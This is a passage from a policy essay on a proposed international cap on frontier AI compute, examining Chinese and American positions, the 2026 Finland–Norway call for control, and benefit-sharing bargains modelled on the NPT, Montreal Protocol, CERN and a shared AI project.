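China comes closer to making the lock-out objection. In July, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that digital supply chains were being "deliberately severed" (*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, 2026). The paper also opposed "small-circle governance" and rules that one country imposes on others (quoted in Henan government, *China's cyber governance stance hailed*, 2026). At the Geneva meeting, the Chinese ambassador defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on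 "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). In September, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned against letting individual countries and a few companies monopolise AI resources (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026).

These complaints apply more to American export controls than to a cap. China could hardly claim that others had imposed the MIRI draft on it, because it would have a veto from the start. Brazil or Indonesia could make that claim, and could cite China's own criticism of small circles when objecting to a council of two.

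Chinese officials also accept that AI could escape human control. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls for prompt safeguards against this risk and for a framework built on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel. A day earlier, several American AI executives' calls for slower development had drawn a cooler response from him. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

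China has meanwhile founded an organisation to help developing countries speed up their AI development, a purpose that would be hard to reconcile with a freeze. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records the signing in Shanghai of an agreement to create the body, called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The statement also supports equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, and urges leading AI companies to pursue research with prudence. A government could read the call for prudence as support for a slowdown, but it is too vague to commit China to one.

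### The September call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the closest a group of governments has yet come to requesting limits. It lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, India, Britain and France did not sign.

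The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing with independent evaluators before they release a model. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

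Crossing one of these thresholds would lead to a meeting, and the developer could apparently continue in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and names no technical thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that the call doesn't directly propose a slowdown. The signatories also couldn't enforce a cap by themselves because, of the places that dominate the supply of advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed.

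The call suggests that some countries that don't build frontier AI are also concerned about it. Kenya and South Africa signed a text calling for oversight and for governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Any treaty they joined would probably have to provide oversight without widening that gap.

### The American refusal and the talks with China

The United States objects for nearly the opposite reason. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that binding limits would let other countries catch up with America or overtake it. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat, and doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" AI means. They also think inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give. They say nuclear inspectors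 have an easier job because bomb components are scarce, expensive or hard to move.

Their point about values matters less for a compute cap, since inspectors would mainly count chips and operations. The point about access is more serious, because the MIRI draft would have American companies show their training code to Chinese inspectors, and nobody has tested whether the companies would agree. But the argument does not support the claim that a cap locks out weaker countries, because most of them would gain if it let the rest of the world catch up with the United States.

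President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his September address to the General Assembly, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. But he does not oppose every agreement. After meeting President Xi in November, he said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He ruled out anything that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

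The US and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, with a further exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official versions. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI" where China writes "AI". By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents.

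Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks, and Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent treated the agreement as separate from the AI race, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

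None of the announced results limits how capable AI may become. They could still help with a later treaty, which would need shared tests and a way to report accidents. For now, the two countries that could make a cap work are not negotiating one in public, so planning a bargain with all the other countries means preparing in case those two change their minds, which they may never do.

### What "benefit sharing" could mean

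If the leading powers did want a cap, they could offer other countries something in exchange. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes sharing the inputs to AI (such as chips and skills), access to finished systems, and money. The reasons it gives for sharing include economic development, helping poorer countries to control their own technology, and winning partners for AI governance. A bargain that trades benefits for a cap starts from the aim of winning partners, but many of the countries it is aimed at care most about controlling their own technology.

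*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a well-known proposal for sharing money, suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits. This would fit badly with a cap, because companies barred from building much more powerful AI are less likely to earn such profits. A country that accepted the cap in return for a share of them might get very little.

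### Technical help, as under the NPT

Much of the help that the NPT promises with peaceful nuclear technology goes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which works in about 150 countries and territories. A large part of it concerns medicine, farming and water. In the 1990s, for example, the agency helped Zanzibar get rid of the tsetse fly by releasing millions of males sterilised with radiation.

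Such help counters the third premise, that a cap removes valuable technology. An AI treaty could pay for programs that read X-rays or identify crop diseases, and for training people to use and adapt them. These programs would need little computing power and would hardly bring anyone closer to superintelligence.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives countries useful but modest help with peaceful nuclear technology. The main fund for this help had a target of a little under €100 million a year in the mid-2020s, or about €650,000 for each country. Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues but contribute to this fund voluntarily, and developing countries have complained about the difference for decades. The help is also a poor reward for joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because the agency gives it to some states outside the treaty, including Pakistan.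 This benefits those states, since refusing to join has not cut them off from every peaceful use of nuclear technology.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states receiving IAEA assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. It is hard to tell how much the assistance contributed, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for it. Nicholas Miller (2017) argued in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear programmes also attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

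The lesson for AI is probably to share specific applications generously but be careful about sharing general methods. Unfortunately, a country needs general methods if it wants to stop depending on foreign help.

### More time and more money, as under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to push countries to join, but it also gave poorer countries an incentive to do so. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could put off its obligations for ten years. Under later amendments, rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, with small exceptions, while developing countries had until 2010.

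Rich members also financed a Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. It pays the agreed incremental cost of complying. If a factory has to buy new equipment because its refrigerators need a different coolant, the fund can cover only the extra expense. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. Both had by 1992.

This answered the complaint of unfairness well, because countries that had done little to cause the problem got lighter duties and help with their costs. Developing countries met the 2010 deadline almost entirely. But scientists later traced much of a post-2012 rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China, and Indian manufacturers complained that the foreign owners of a replacement technology were asking too much for it.

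The grace period would work badly for AI. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total quantity of chemicals that all countries release. Suppose the world releases 100 tonnes a year, 15 of them from developing countries, and those countries continue at that rate for ten years after everyone else stops. They add 150 tonnes, or eighteen months of the old world total, which is bad but limited. But the harm that supporters of an AI cap fear could come from a single training run, so exempting one country might be enough to allow it.

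An exemption would also become more generous over time if members lowered the cap to offset more efficient methods. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a country still under the original limit could use 243 times as much computation as the others.

A treaty could safely offer a grace period for administrative requirements. For instance, a country might have five years to set up its own licensing office, while the treaty's technical staff checked its larger projects. That would be convenient, but it wouldn't restore access to any technology the treaty forbids.

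The fund is a better model, although the costs of an AI freeze would be harder to define. A refrigerator maker can add up what it spends on new equipment, and a government could do the same for inspectors and secure buildings. But nobody can calculate the value of the medicines that a forbidden AI system might have discovered, so negotiators would probably have to agree on a lump sum without measuring the loss.

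### Models and chips

Members could also offer free or cheap use of existing models and help other countries get the chips they need. These offers come closest to what developing countries asked for in 2026. They answer part of the third premise, and also part of the fourth, because the leaders would otherwise keep most of the world's chips.

A national training centre would be cheap by the standards of international funds. The 390 H100 chips needed to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in a month cost about $12 million at 2025 prices, before buildings, electricity and staff. Chips for a hundred such centres would cost about $1.2 billion. Governments have agreed to a similar sum before, in the Montreal fund's $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026. The chips would have to stay in separate, monitored buildings, because all 39,000 together could reach the ceiling in about seven hours.

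A treaty that limited chip production would also give its members a way to narrow the gap without taking anybody's chips. As old chips wore out, members could reserve some of the replacements for countries that had few. Suppose the world's stock stays constant and owners replace a fifth of it each year. Members distribute a fraction *a* of the replacements by population, and existing owners get the rest in proportion to what they have. A country with a share s₀ of the chips and a share q of the world's people will have, after n years, a share of

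s = q − (q − s₀) × (1 − 0.2a)ⁿ.

Brazil has about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power, by the estimate given at the UN forum, and about 2.6% of its people. Its share would grow as follows:

| Replacements distributed by population | Brazil's share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| A quarter | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Half | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| All | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Even the quarter would multiply Brazil's share by almost four in five years. It would also steadily shrink the American share, which makes it hard to ask of the country whose companies design most of the chips. And it assumes that Brazil could pay for the chips and power them. The South Centre warned that access without the ability to use AI would not amount to inclusion, and Cai and Guan likewise consider skills, datasets and computing power more important than being a signatory.

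A more obvious weakness of access to somebody else's model is that the owner can switch it off. The American order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, but a hospital that relied on one of them could not have known at the start how long the order would last.

Countries with reactors have long had the same worry about fuel. In 2019 the IAEA began stocking a reserve in Kazakhstan that can hold up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. A member of the agency that accepts full inspections can buy from it if political events cut off its normal supply. No country is known to have used the reserve, so it is hard to judge how much it reassures them. An AI version might keep copies of some approved models, and enough chips to run them, in several neutral countries. Opening it to any country that accepted inspections, including states outside the treaty, would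 also reduce the effect that the second premise describes.

### Votes

Giving a country a seat on the governing body requires no transfer of chips or money, and it addresses the part of the fairness complaint about who makes the rules. Having a say in later changes would also make the country's consent more meaningful. Adding members with vetoes to the MIRI draft's two-member council would make decisions very difficult, but there are other ways to share power.

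The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they can't reach a consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When all fourteen vote, at least ten have to agree, so any five members can block a decision. Four from the same group can also block one, but no country can block one alone.

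An AI council could use the same rule, with the countries that own most of the chips in one group. The other countries could then stop that group from quietly raising the cap for its own companies, and a hundred small states could not outvote the group.

The United States and China would probably still insist on vetoes over the cap itself, which they regard as a matter of national security, but they might give up vetoes over money and the distribution of chips. That concession would be valuable to other governments, though less so to one with no staff who can evaluate an AI model, because it would have to rely on somebody else's advice when it voted.

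### A shared project

A more ambitious offer is to let countries jointly develop the AI they are barred from developing alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium everywhere else and share the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a milder version, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire leading systems for countries without them. The paper acknowledges that spreading such a powerful technology would also spread its dangers.

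A joint project answers more of the objection than the other offers do. Members would own part of the only project allowed to develop the technology, so they would not have given it up for good. The project could also provide the evidence that would let them raise the cap, which is why the MIRI team lists a cautious, globally monitored project among its possible conditions for ending the halt.

The nuclear precedents are discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union would not accept that, or the loss of its veto over punishments. An AI project would begin with a similar problem if American companies kept their best models while everyone else waited.

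Countries did build smaller nuclear partnerships. In the 1970s Iran lent France about $1 billion and took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with a plant in France. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and cancelled its nuclear plans. When it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991, and Iranian officials have often used the episode to explain why they want to enrich uranium at home. Iran was partly to blame, but a shareholder in a plant abroad clearly depends on the host country.

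Secrets can also leak out of a partnership. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a uranium enrichment company owned jointly by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Model weights would be much easier to carry than a centrifuge.

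CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a more encouraging example. Its members have shared the costs and results since 1954. But CERN can publish its results because they pose no threat, whereas publishing methods for building advanced AI would defeat the cap. Joint development would also make little difference if an advanced system escaped control.

### Why the promises are hard to enforce

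A country that accepts a cap gives up its options now and receives most of the benefits later. It has to ask how long the other side will keep paying. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the benefits stop for good. A promise of twenty years of benefits is then worth, on average,

0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰ ≈ 7.9

years of them. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the promise is worth about 16 years. A sceptical government might therefore want twice as much as a trusting one before it signed.

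The obvious remedy is to hand over something the provider can't take back. But that tends to be the riskier thing to hand over:

| Offer | Premises it answers | Can the provider take it back? | Could it spread dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools and training | Third | Support, yes; skills, no | Very little |
| Money | Fourth | Yes, until it is paid | Very little |
| Online use of existing models | Third and fourth, in part | At any moment | Some, but the owner can cut off abusers |
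| Chips in monitored centres | Third and fourth, in part | Not easily, though chips wear out | Yes, if the country expels the inspectors |
| Downloadable model weights | Third and fourth, in part | No | Yes, permanently |
| Votes | Fourth; second, slightly | Only by changing the treaty | Only through bad decisions |
| A share in a joint project | First, third and fourth | The host can withhold the results | Yes, through theft or an accident |

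The owner of an online model can cut off a terrorist's access, but can also cut off a country's access to put pressure on it in a trade dispute. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, which protects the countries that have them from this pressure but also lets terrorists keep using them.

Money is the main exception, so it is an attractive form of compensation even if these countries would prefer something else. Members could pay it before the cap took effect. At a 3% return after inflation, an endowment of about $33 billion would provide $1 billion a year indefinitely. Cai and Guan report that private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, so the endowment would equal about 12% of that. An independent trustee would have to hold the money in several countries so that no single government could freeze it all.

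The Montreal Protocol also protects developing countries that can't meet their obligations because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived. Such a country can notify the secretariat. The other members must then decide what to do, and in the meantime they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it. This gives the country some leverage over the donors that the NPT's Article IV does not provide.

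An AI treaty couldn't safely copy this in full, because a country could then exceed the cap whenever a donor was late. But the treaty could withhold something donors want, such as their companies' allocation of replacement chips, until they caught up on their payments. The United States and China would have to agree to this penalty in advance, and it would be hard to enforce against either of them.
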